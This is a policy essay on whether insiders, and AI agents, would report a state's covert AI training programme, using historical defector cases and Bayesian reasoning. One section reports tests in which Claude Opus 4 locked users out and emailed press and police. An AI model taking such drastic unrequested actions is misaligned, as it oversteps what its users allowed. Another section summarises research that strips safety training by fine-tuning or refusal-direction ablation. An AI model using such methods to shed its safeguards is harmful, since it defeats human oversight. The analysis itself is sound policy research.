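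| Six spies among all Manhattan Project staff | 1.6 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| One defector among 1,000 informed Biopreparat staff | 6 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% | 21% |
| Grimes's highest rate | 2.5 in 10,000 | 4% | 31% | 60% |
| Six spies among 1,000 informed Manhattan Project staff | 2 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |

In a programme with 500 informed people, the historical evidence is consistent with almost any chance that someone would report it, from practically zero to almost certain. The two highest reporting rates come from an American laboratory in peacetime and from spies helping an ally, so neither fits a state that executes people for this kind of disclosure. For such a state, a planner who needs a single figure should probably put the chance below 10%.

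### Automation and the shrinking staff

A covert programme may soon be more likely to have 50 staff than 500, because companies are already handing research work to AI agents and a state could do the same in secret. People still matter in this work, but Scher expects the balance to shift substantially from people to AI within several years. By the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems may be doing a large share of AI research, or even all of it.

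If AI agents take over routine work such as monitoring training runs, insiders are less likely to discover a forbidden run, because people notice such runs while doing that work. The engineer at the weather-modelling centre found the secret run while tracing a fault through the job logs. If an agent had fixed the fault, a human might never have opened the logs.

Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI systems take over all the engineering, some people will still be needed to lead the organisation, maintain the buildings and perhaps oversee the AI systems. This is awkward for a treaty body seeking informants, because the leaders are the people who chose to cheat and the maintenance staff may understand very little of the work.

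Research on algorithms could need even fewer people. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A few researchers with AI agents and a small server could do such work almost anywhere. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the researchers would be easier to notice when they tested theirs at full scale.

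The few who remain may, however, be more willing to talk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that the risk of a leak grows with the importance of the development as well as the number of people who know about it. Somebody who fears that the system could escape human control has a stronger reason to report than somebody who has noticed a paperwork violation. But if a staff of 500 falls to 50, each remaining person has to become ten times as likely to report to keep the overall chance of a report the same. A state choosing only 50 people can also vet them more carefully.

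### Could the AI system report it?

If AI agents replace the engineers, they could perhaps replace the whistleblowers too. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI agents to report violations, and this is plausible. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 came across what looked like serious wrongdoing by its users. When the testers gave it access to a computer and told it to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out or emailed the press and the police.

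A state running a covert AI programme would have several ways to stop the AI system from reporting it. It could keep the system on an isolated network, so that any message would reach only the programme's own staff. It could also tell the system that the government had declared the run and that inspectors had approved it. An AI agent that sees only the files it is given has even less chance of checking such a claim than an engineer on the programme does.

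The state could also remove the reporting behaviour from a model. Developers shape a model's conduct by further training after it has learned from its main data, and anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can train it again. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that they could largely stop 13 openly available models from refusing harmful requests by erasing one pattern in each model's internal activity. Later models may resist such changes better, but a state that trains its own model can leave the reporting behaviour out.

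The people who remove the behaviour or leave it out would have something to report, but there would be very few of them. If three engineers reported at the same rate as informed Biopreparat staff, they would raise the chance of a report by about 0.06 percentage points over three years.

Having many AI agents in the programme doesn't make a report much more likely either, because copies of one model aren't independent witnesses. A change to the model changes every copy. The state could also use the same agents to search its employees' messages for signs of disloyalty, which would lower p for the humans who remain. Scher argues that inspectors have an advantage with AI systems because monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can use this advantage only on systems they know about.

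### The estimates in *AI 2040: Plan A*

If few people are likely to report, a treaty depends more on how large a programme a state could hide. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, addresses this. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to control AI development together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

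A supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. The estimate is for a scenario in which China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and the United States carries out the plan's policies equally well. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

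Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the result as 98.5% of existing chips found and 1.5% hidden. It says a project using only the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses today's public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and expects that investigators could trace most of the rest. That would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. The paper treats this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster and recommends whistleblower programmes as one way to find such a site. The lower figure in *Plan A* depends on two governments searching for chips together, with access to company records.

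The number of chips a state has also affects the chance of a report, because a state with fewer chips needs more time and has to keep its programme secret for longer. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion six times slower. At the Biopreparat rate, if 500 people know the secret, the chance of a report rises from 9% over three years to 28% over ten. If only 50 people know, the chance over ten years is 3%.

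The scenario does not rely on such odds. According to the scenario, other countries would very probably detect a covert project of this size, but the confidence that none exists by 2040 rests partly on lie detectors and monitoring technology that nobody has yet built. The extra time helps only against a programme that needs years to become dangerous. If the violation is a single three-month training run, the same rate among 500 informed people gives a 0.8% chance that anyone reports it before it ends.

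## How can a true report be told from a false one?

A treaty body that receives the engineer's letter has to decide whether to believe it. American intelligence agencies faced similar decisions before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They believed a defector who had invented a biological weapons programme and discounted one who correctly said that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named Curveball, arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999, according to a CBS News report cited by the National Security Archive. He told German intelligence that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks to hide them from United Nations inspectors. He said he had been present in 1998 when an accident at one of these laboratories killed 12 workers.

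The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* (2005) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. President George W. Bush had appointed the commission to find out why American intelligence on Iraq had been wrong. German officers questioned Curveball and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let Americans question him, saying that he refused to talk to Americans and spoke no English. An American official did meet him once, in May 2000, to look for medical signs that he had been near a germ weapon. The results were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover.

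The DIA's collectors did not try to find out who he was, because they saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that analysts should judge the source. The CIA's analysts could judge little except whether the story was technically plausible, which it was. The story also fitted what people already suspected. Deseret News' *WMDs were mostly defector tales* reports that UN inspectors had guessed that such trucks might exist.

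Some early evidence contradicted Curveball. Satellite images of the site where he said the trucks operated showed a wall across their supposed route. Analysts suggested that Iraq had built a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In autumn 2002 a German intelligence representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but that Germany would deny this in public. CIA officers disagree about how far up the agency this warning went. The commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder as it moved up the hierarchy and onto paper, and that it never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell. Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003.

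The agencies also thought they had corroboration. Their joint assessment of October 2002 cited several sources for the mobile laboratories, but the three besides the main source had supplied only one report each. One of the three later retracted his statement. Another came from the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group led by Ahmed Chalabi. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, so analysts began using it again two months later.

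A CIA memorandum added that American contractors had copied Curveball's design and shown that it worked. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), Milton Leitenberg, the historian of the Soviet programme, investigated and concluded that nobody had built a working copy. The contractors had apparently produced only drawings.

Simple checks on Curveball's past eventually exposed him. After the invasion, his former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret work began. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. When the CIA was finally able to question him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. The CIA suspected that he had lied to get asylum, but in a Guardian interview reprinted by Common Dreams (2011), he admitted inventing the story and said he had wanted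 to topple the regime. He also said that German intelligence had confronted him with a denial from his former boss, and that it kept taking him seriously even after he retracted his story (DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report*).

The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts into changing their judgments. It blamed poor vetting, and analysts who had "shifted the burden of proof" by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. But the Carnegie Endowment (2005) points to a passage late in the report about two CIA analysts who lost their posts for "causing waves" over Curveball's reliability.

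A treaty body could avoid some of these failures by meeting the engineer in person and by withdrawing every report from a source it no longer trusts. Checking the engineer's past would be harder. The Americans got Curveball's employment history by occupying his country, but the state accused of running a covert AI programme would hold the engineer's records and could alter them.

### Al-Haideri and the exile group

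The INC also supplied Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, a civil engineer who said he had renovated secret weapons facilities in wells, in private villas and under a Baghdad hospital. A CIA officer gave him a lie-detector test in Thailand on December 17, 2001. He failed badly, according to an interview with the journalist James Bamford in WNYC Studios' *Hired Hand*. Three days later, the *New York Times* published his claims on its front page. American officials took him back to Iraq in early 2004 to point out the sites, and found no evidence that anyone had used them for weapons. The newspaper's editors told readers that they, like the administration, appeared to have been "taken in" (The New York Times' *NYTimes explains its flawed Iraq reporting* (2004)).

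The INC source who seemed to confirm Curveball's story passed his lie-detector test (Orton, 2019, *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress*), but the DIA later called him a fabricator. Al-Haideri's story spread even though he had failed his test.

Muhammad al-Zubaidi, a former INC field leader, later said that senior figures in the group had coached its defectors. He produced diaries as proof, which Rampton describes. The diaries suggest that the defectors at first spoke precisely about things such as missile stocks, and added the most dramatic claims about weapons production later. A treaty body could guard against coaching by recording an insider's full account before anyone else discusses it with them.

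The commission found that the group's sources had little effect on the agencies' overall conclusions, and Orton, who is sympathetic to the group, points out that its information on Iraq's internal security services was largely accurate. But accurate details about one subject can make a source's inventions about another more convincing.

### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries. When he fled to Jordan in August 1995, the Iraqi government could not know how much he would tell. It released a large cache of hidden documents, which it said Kamel had concealed on his farm, and admitted to a far bigger biological weapons programme than outsiders had suspected. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had made about 30,000 litres of biological agents and loaded some of them into bombs and 25 missile warheads. Kamel's departure alone brought out more information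 than most insiders' testimony does. It was not the only cause, since UN inspectors had confronted Iraq earlier in 1995 with evidence of suspicious imports.

On August 22 the chief UN inspector, Rolf Ekéus, and two colleagues questioned Kamel in Amman for about three hours. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the inspectors' record of the meeting, Kamel said Iraq had secretly kept blueprints, computer disks and two missile launchers. He also said that "nothing remained" of its biological weapons and that he had personally ordered the destruction of the chemical ones.

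Kamel's account of the destruction should have carried some weight, because he had turned against the regime and had little to gain by clearing it. But the inspectors had reasons to doubt it. One of them told Kamel that they could find no traces of the destruction. Kamel said at one point that it followed the inspectors' first visits, and at another that it came before them. Ekéus later said in *Rolf Ekeus Dismantling Saddam Arsenal*, published in Middle East Quarterly, that Iraq had given no conclusive evidence for some of the chemical agents it claimed to have destroyed in secret.

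Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* describes a CIA review that concluded Iraq had released the documents in a real attempt to come clean. But other governments took them as proof that Iraq had been lying all along, and inspections became more intrusive. Since Iraq also said the weapons were gone, Kamel's saying the same could look like a repetition of the official story.

In February 1996 Kamel accepted a promise of pardon and went back to Iraq, where gunmen killed him within days. Ekéus had hoped to question him again after studying the documents. In the months before the invasion, Bush and Powell both cited Kamel's defection in their case against Iraq but left out his statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. *Newsweek* reported the omitted statement shortly before the war, according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*. American investigators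 who searched Iraq afterwards found he had been essentially right.

An AI insider who wanted to report that a violation had ended would be in a worse position than Kamel. Destroyed warheads leave fragments that inspectors can dig up. If the insider reports that the government has stopped the training run and deleted the model, inspectors may find nothing to confirm it, and nobody can prove that no copy exists.

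### How much should one report change?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It keeps apart two things that the analysts of Curveball's reports ran together: how likely the programme seemed beforehand, and how much the report adds. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that a covert AI programme exists are the chance that it does divided by the chance that it does not. The likelihood ratio for an insider's report is the chance of receiving such a report if the programme exists, divided by the chance of receiving it if the programme does not exist.

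Suppose the treaty body thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a state is running a covert AI programme. It then receives a report that is four times as likely to be made if the programme exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. If the treaty body inspected every site on evidence this strong, it would find nothing about five times in six. That error rate may be acceptable for inspections, but it would be far too high for air strikes.

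A second report of the same strength, from someone with no connection to the first source, multiplies the odds by four again. The odds become 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%.

Two sources from one exile network count for less than two independent sources, because the second may only be repeating the first. Suppose each source, working independently, has a 40% chance of reporting a programme that exists and a 10% chance of reporting one that does not, which gives each report a likelihood ratio of four. Now suppose there is an even chance that the network has coached the second source to repeat the first one's story. Given the first report, the chance of the second is 70% if the programme exists (half of 100% plus half of 40%) and 55% if it does not (half of 100% plus half of 10%). The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore 70/55, or about 1.3, so it raises the probability that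 the programme exists from 17% to only 21%, and it would add nothing if the coaching were certain.

Iraq offers examples of this problem. Orton describes an INC defector who gave American officials the address and telephone number of a man he said would confirm his account. The INC told Senate staff that it had supplied the same information to officials and to the writers of 108 press articles (The American Conservative's *John Hannah*). An official who read a claim in an intelligence report and then in a newspaper could easily have counted it twice. The Silberman-Robb Commission noticed a similar effect in the president's daily intelligence briefing, where successive articles based on one source looked like confirmations of one another.

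Protecting an insider's identity makes it more likely that one source will be counted as two. If an engineer writes to the treaty body and also talks to a foreign intelligence service, and both conceal their source, the other parties will see two reports that seem independent. The treaty body could give each of its own sources a code number to show which reports came from the same person, but an intelligence service would probably refuse to say whether it had the same source.

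Bayes' rule also shows what the analysts got wrong about the wall. If an open road would have made Curveball's story more likely, the wall had to make it less likely. The possibility of deception could reduce this effect but not remove it. Years of fruitless searching should likewise have made the story less likely, but in one memorandum the CIA took the inspectors' failure to find mobile laboratories as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

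The calculation's weak point is the ratio of four, which nobody can measure. It depends as much on the rate of false reports as on the rate of true ones. If insiders came forward at the rate that Biopreparat's informed staff defected, 500 of them would have about a 9% chance of producing a report in three years. Such a report would be four times as likely if the programme exists only if the chance of a false one over the same period were about 2%. At these rates a treaty body would learn very little from silence, since three years without a report would lower a 5% suspicion only to about 4.7%.

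### What war adds

War makes true reports less likely and false ones more likely. Suppose it frightens enough insiders to halve the chance of a true report, from 9% to 4.5%, and gives enough people a motive to make false reports that the chance of one doubles, from 2.25% to 4.5%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to 1, and a letter to the treaty body is no longer evidence of a violation. The treaty body might still suspect the state more than it did in peacetime, because a state at war has more reason to cheat, but the letter would not add to that suspicion.

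Many people would have a motive to lie. An enemy intelligence service could send a false defector to justify an attack on a data centre or to win over neutral countries. An exile group could lie in the hope that a foreign army would remove the government, as Curveball said he did. Intelligence services might also plant informants inside exile groups. According to a statement in the Congressional Record (2006), American agencies had repeatedly warned that hostile services had penetrated the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group.

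The accused state could also plant a false report about itself. If the report led inspectors to a building where they found no violation, they might hesitate to act on a later report from a real insider. The United States used a double agent to deceive Moscow about its own biological weapons during the Cold War, so a state could plausibly pretend to have a secret programme.

A report can also be false because it relies on forged documents. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The CIA did not examine them properly for months, and its earlier reports on the sale, which were based on the same forgeries, remained in use. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it saw at once that they were fakes. They contained misspelled words, wrong official titles and forged signatures,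 and one gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

A forger with a current AI model would not make such mistakes, because the model could check every date against a calendar and every title against official records. Job logs are even easier to fake than diplomatic papers because they are plain text in a regular format, without stamps or signatures. A model could produce two months of logs, with believable faults and restarts, in an afternoon.

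Because AI can forge logs, an accused state can also dismiss an honest engineer's genuine logs as fake. Logs are harder to dismiss if the hardware signs them with a cryptographic key that only those machines hold. But a state hiding a data centre would not register its keys with the treaty body, so inspectors would have nothing to check the signatures against.

In peacetime, an inspection could settle many of these doubts. But the consensus rule in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory, and during a war any state could refuse one by saying that it was keeping enemy spies away from a military site. Even a completed inspection may come too late to matter. Three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors searched the site Curveball had described and found nothing to support his story, but the invasion of Iraq still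 began the following month.

### What outsiders can check about an AI site

Without an inspection, the treaty body would have to test the engineer's report piece by piece from outside.

| What the engineer claims | What outsiders could check | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre exists | Satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment | What the computers do |
| It uses a great deal of power | Heat, substations and grid records | Whether the load comes from AI chips |
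| The state bought several thousand AI chips | Suppliers' records, customs data and resale contracts | Whether the chips are at this site |
| The engineer works there | Former colleagues, publications and travel history | Whether the engineer saw the run |
| The chips are training a model above the cap | Almost nothing | Whether the central claim is true |

The claim that matters most is the hardest to check. American agencies confirmed that some buildings were where Curveball said they were, but one CIA officer argued in December 2002 that this showed only that he had been there. Power use could mislead a treaty body in the same way. Several thousand AI chips with their cooling draw several megawatts, but so can a large computer used for weather forecasting.

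Inspectors could test a report further by asking for something that only a person with current access would know. An engineer might say, for example, that the cluster will stop for maintenance between two and six on Thursday morning. If sensors outside the country record a drop in heat at those hours, the report becomes much more credible, because an exile or an enemy forger could hardly have predicted it. The test would not rule out a trap, since an informant planted by the accused state could also know the schedule. It also wouldn't work at a site where heat from other work hid the drop.

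The engineer may be able to prove a violation without showing what the chips are training. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks: accounting for how known AI data centres are used, and making sure that nobody has hidden ones. The engineer's government has declared every large data centre except this one, so evidence that it holds several thousand AI chips would show that the declaration was false. Purchase records and heat measurements might together provide that evidence. It would be harder to verify a report from an insider at a declared data centre that one of its permitted jobs is secretly a forbidden training run. The two jobs can look the same from outside, so the treaty body would have little to go on except the insider's word and logs that anyone could have written.

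## Do rewards and asylum bring insiders forward?

Many of the AI proposals would offer insiders money, asylum or both to encourage them to report violations. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and used interviews and press reports to work out each person's motives. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27% of the cases and a grudge in at least a third. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and four received death threats.

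The figure for money probably understates the effect rewards can have, because only four of the 30 people used a procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report. They recommend paying AI whistleblowers generously, partly because some would give up very lucrative careers.

The study is a much poorer guide to treason. The lists contain people whose reports succeeded and became famous, so they leave out those who reported in vain or kept quiet, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. If fear silences nine in ten potential whistleblowers, the tenth may well be unusually principled, but knowing this does not help a treaty body reach the other nine. Almost three-quarters of the cases are American, and most of these people could hire a lawyer or talk to a newspaper without risking their lives.

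The cases closest to the engineer's are those of Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who gave classified files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, a contractor who sent a secret report to a news site. Both tried to stay anonymous and failed. Manning received a 35-year sentence, most of which President Obama later commuted, and Winner received more than five years. A military court acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy, a charge that can carry the death penalty, but a court in a state running a covert AI programme might convict an insider of a similar charge.

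At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in the sample reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is fairly quick for reporting a fraud but could be too slow for a forbidden training run.

### Why a share of the fine would not work

Beri and Baker, like Scher, take the awards of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as their main model. A whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the penalties, which must exceed $1 million. The SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The year before, it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people.

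The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists China among the top five foreign sources of tips. People living under an authoritarian government will evidently write to an American regulator, although reporting problems in a company's accounts is far less dangerous than reporting a secret military site.

The SEC pays every whistleblower award from a fund financed by violators' penalties. In 2025 one whistleblower who had saved investigators a good deal of time qualified for an award but received nothing, because the SEC had not yet collected any money. This would be normal under an AI treaty, because the usual penalties for a state, such as trade sanctions or a ban on buying chips, cost the violator money but raise none to pay whistleblowers.

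States have occasionally had to pay compensation. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council took part of Iraq's oil revenue to compensate victims of the invasion of Kuwait, and the payments totaled about $52 billion. But this was possible only because Iraq had lost a war and all five permanent members of the council, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed.

A treaty body could instead pay fixed sums from money its members contributed in advance. The SEC's fund held about $319 million at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, enough for some 60 awards of $5 million each. The US State Department already pays fixed rewards, mostly for information about terrorism. In 2003 it paid $30 million to an informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's two sons were hiding. American troops occupied Iraq by then and could protect the informant.

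A $5 million reward might not impress a leading researcher. Beri and Baker mention a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The reward would mean much more to a network engineer at a government data centre, who would also have to weigh it against the risk of execution.

Suppose the engineer sees a 20% chance that the treaty body will confirm the report and pay, and wants an extra $1 million in expected reward for each percentage point of added risk of death. If better police methods raise that risk by five points, the expected reward has to rise by $5 million, so the reward itself has to rise by $25 million. A safer channel that removes those five points is worth as much to the engineer and may cost the treaty body far less. The figures are invented, and few people put such an exact dollar value on their own lives, but the example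 shows why an uncertain payment does little to offset a serious danger.

### Operation Moolah

During the Korean War, the United States badly wanted a MiG-15, the Soviet-built jet that Communist pilots were flying against American jets. *Memorandum in re Surrendered MIG* (Cutler, 1953) describes General Mark Clark's April 1953 offer of $50,000 to any pilot who landed a modern combat aircraft in South Korea, with another $50,000 for the first. The offer also guaranteed refuge and, on request, secrecy about the pilot's name.

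American bombers dropped more than a million leaflets along the Yalu River, but no pilot defected before the armistice in July 1953. *The US Failed to Capture a MiG-15* (2026) explains that the North Korean pilots were based in Manchuria and never saw the leaflets.

On September 21, 1953, Lieutenant No Kum-sok, aged 21, flew a MiG-15 from an airfield near Pyongyang to Kimpo air base near Seoul in 17 minutes. He always said he had not known about the reward. Kadena Air Base's *The MiG-15 and the Kadena Connection* accepts this and adds that the US Air Force had set no money aside to pay him. According to a footnote in Cutler's memorandum, however, he asked for the reward on landing. Lieutenant No's account is the more idealistic one, so he had some reason to prefer it, but it also fits what is known about where the pilots were based.

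He later said the offer would also have failed because North Korean pilots could not listen to South Korean radio, would have suspected a trick, and did not know what a dollar could buy. He thought a guaranteed job and a home in North America would have tempted them more. An AI engineer today would know the value of the money but could be just as suspicious of the person offering it.

An offer can have an effect even if nobody accepts it. Cutler records that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep the reward open because Soviet commanders would no longer know which pilots to trust. Clark believed the first leaflets had kept the MiGs on the ground for eight days, but other records show that about 166 of them flew within four days. A standing reward for AI insiders might similarly make a cheating state waste time investigating loyal staff. It might also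 lead the state to watch everyone more closely, including anyone about to report.

### Ukraine's payments to Russian pilots

Ukraine could reach Russian pilots more easily because they have phones. In March 2022, its state arms company offered $1 million for a captured combat aircraft and $500,000 for a helicopter. Ukrainian intelligence officers recruited Maksim Kuzminov online, according to CBS News' *He defected by flying a Russian helicopter into Ukraine* (2024). On August 9, 2023, he flew a military helicopter across the front line, below radar coverage.

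Kuzminov said he opposed the invasion and did not want to take part in it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian pilot who defected to Ukraine killed in Spain* (2024) reports that his family had already moved to Ukraine and that he received $500,000. The agreement also covered new identity documents and protection for his family, according to Michigan Public (2024). Ukrainian forces killed two other men on board, who had not known about the plan.

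He could have stayed in Ukraine but moved to the Spanish coast, where many Russians and Ukrainians live. In February 2024 gunmen shot him six times in a parking garage and drove over his body. *A Russian defector's killing raises spectre of hit squads*, by Schwirtz and Bautista, reports that investigators took this as a message, and that the killers left cartridge cases of a type common in the former Communist bloc. Spanish intelligence sources had no doubt that Russia was responsible but said proof would be hard to find, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Spanish intelligence has no doubt Russia ordered murder of pilot* (2024).

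Ukraine described Kuzminov as the first Russian pilot to defect since the full-scale invasion, according to The Irish Times' *Spain shooting* (2024). By that account, only one pilot had defected in almost 18 months of war, despite very large rewards. We can't tell how much the money mattered to him, because the same deal also got his family out of Russia.

Pilots differ from AI insiders in two important ways. A pilot's job provides the means of escape, while an engineer has to get past a border guard. A pilot also delivers a machine that the buyer can examine on the runway instead of taking anyone's word for what it is.

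### The offer to Iraq's scientists

In Iraq, the UN Security Council tried offering insiders a way out of the country rather than a reward. Resolution 1441, which it adopted in November 2002, entitled inspectors to question any Iraqi in private, in a place the inspectors chose, and to help the person and family members leave Iraq for the interview. The United States pressed the inspectors to use this power quickly.

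No one left Iraq to be interviewed by the UN inspectors. On March 7, 2003, chief inspector Hans Blix told the UN Security Council that his staff had asked 38 people for private interviews inside Iraq and that 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. He planned to request interviews abroad soon because he could not rule out official pressure on people who spoke in Iraq. The inspectors withdrew eleven days later, shortly before the invasion.

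Fear is the most obvious reason for the refusals. That February, Colin Powell told the council that Saddam Hussein had ordered officials to treat anyone who agreed to an interview abroad as a spy. Much else in Powell's speech was wrong, but scientists had reason to be afraid even without a written order, because the regime's gunmen had killed Hussein Kamel after it promised him a pardon. Some scientists asked for a tape recorder or an Iraqi official in the room. They could later use a recording to prove to the security police that they had revealed nothing.

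The offer was also incomplete. The resolution did not define "family members", and a scientist with elderly parents, married children and several brothers could hardly take them all. The resolution provided for travel but not for a new home, which neither the United Nations nor the International Atomic Energy Agency could grant. The US Senate considered a bill to give visas to Iraqi weapons scientists, but it never became law. Blix was uncomfortable with the idea and said his organisation was not a "defection agency".

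Some Iraqis publicly treated the offer as an insult. In January 2003 the physicist Faleh Hassan Hamza told reporters that an inspector had offered to get him out of the country as an escort for his sick wife. He compared this to Mafia methods, though he would have had to say something similar even if he had been tempted.

Iraq had no stocks of forbidden weapons by then, so most of these people had no violation to reveal. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's attempt to build uranium centrifuges before the 1991 war, did have evidence to show the inspectors. He had kept drawings and components buried in his Baghdad garden ever since. He did not reveal them when he had the right to an interview abroad. He gave them to American officials in 2003, after the regime had fallen, and the United States then resettled him and his family.

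### Shahram Amiri

Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear researcher, reached the United States after disappearing in 2009 during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. He left his wife and young son in Iran. In June 2010, contradictory videos of him appeared online. In one he said that American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him, and in another he said that he was studying freely in the United States.

In July 2010 the Iranian nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri went to the office in Washington that handles Iran's affairs and asked to go home. American officials said he had come willingly and supplied useful information. They told reporters that the CIA had set aside about $5 million for him, which he was leaving behind, and that they believed Iran had pressured his family.

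Officials in Tehran welcomed Amiri as a hero, and he was photographed holding his son. Iran later imprisoned him and, in August 2016, hanged him for giving vital information to the enemy. American officials had a reason to deny a kidnapping, but Iran's courts later treated his cooperation as voluntary. If the American account is right, he had money, safety and permission to stay, and gave them all up to see his family.

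### What immigration law offers

An insider could gain entry under several American laws or under the refugee law that most countries share, but each has a gap that might leave out an AI whistleblower.

| Legal tool | Whom it admits | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|
| CIA Act of 1949, section 7 | People whose admission serves national security or the intelligence mission, with their immediate family | 100 a year, including relatives |
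| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 | Weapons and other high-technology experts from the former Soviet Union | 750 experts in total, later 950; expired in 2006 |
| S visas | Informants on criminal organisations or terrorism, with close relatives | 200 a year for crime, 50 for terrorism |
| 1951 Refugee Convention | People outside their country with a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds | None |

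Section 7 is the most flexible of these because it lets the government ignore the ordinary immigration rules. The head of the CIA, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service must agree that admitting the person would serve American security or intelligence. This suits a defector or an agent in place, but an engineer who reported only to the treaty body and refused to speak to the CIA might have trouble qualifying.

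An insider also cannot sue the CIA for breaking a promise. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), a couple from the former Soviet bloc said the agency had recruited them as spies, promised to support them for life and later refused to pay. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they could not sue, because courts do not hear cases that depend on a secret espionage agreement.

Congress passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act to let people like Ken Alibek settle without first finding an employer. The law was mainly meant to stop unemployed weapons experts from selling their skills to other governments. Applicants qualified by their expertise and did not need to report a violation. They could use the law because Russia had largely stopped preventing its citizens from leaving.

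Beri and Baker suggest S visas for foreign AI whistleblowers, including people who report breaches of export controls. That could work for a supplier who ships American chips under a false label, since American prosecutors can pursue chip smuggling as a crime. It would be harder to use for the engineer, because a foreign government does not normally break American criminal law by exceeding a treaty's compute cap. Insiders also cannot apply for the visa themselves, because a law-enforcement agency has to request it.

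The Refugee Convention protects people whether or not they are useful to anyone, but only if they fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Prosecution for revealing state secrets is not automatically persecution, since every state punishes such disclosures. The UN refugee agency's handbook says that people fleeing punishment for an ordinary crime are not normally refugees, although an excessive sentence may change that.

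The engineer's best argument is that the report expressed a political opinion, or that the government would treat it as one. In *Grava v. INS* (2000), an American appeals court heard the case of a Filipino customs officer who had accused his superiors of corruption, and accepted that exposing official corruption can count as political opinion. An asylum judge could reasonably extend this to exposing a treaty violation that a government has hidden, but could instead view the engineer as an employee who broke a valid secrecy law. The asylum clause in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would help by making the report itself a reason for protection.

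Even an engineer who loses that argument may be able to stay. The UN Convention against Torture forbids states from sending anyone to a country where they would probably face torture, and European states must not return people to face execution. Like the Refugee Convention, these rules protect only people who have already left their country.

### Relatives and the reach of the home state

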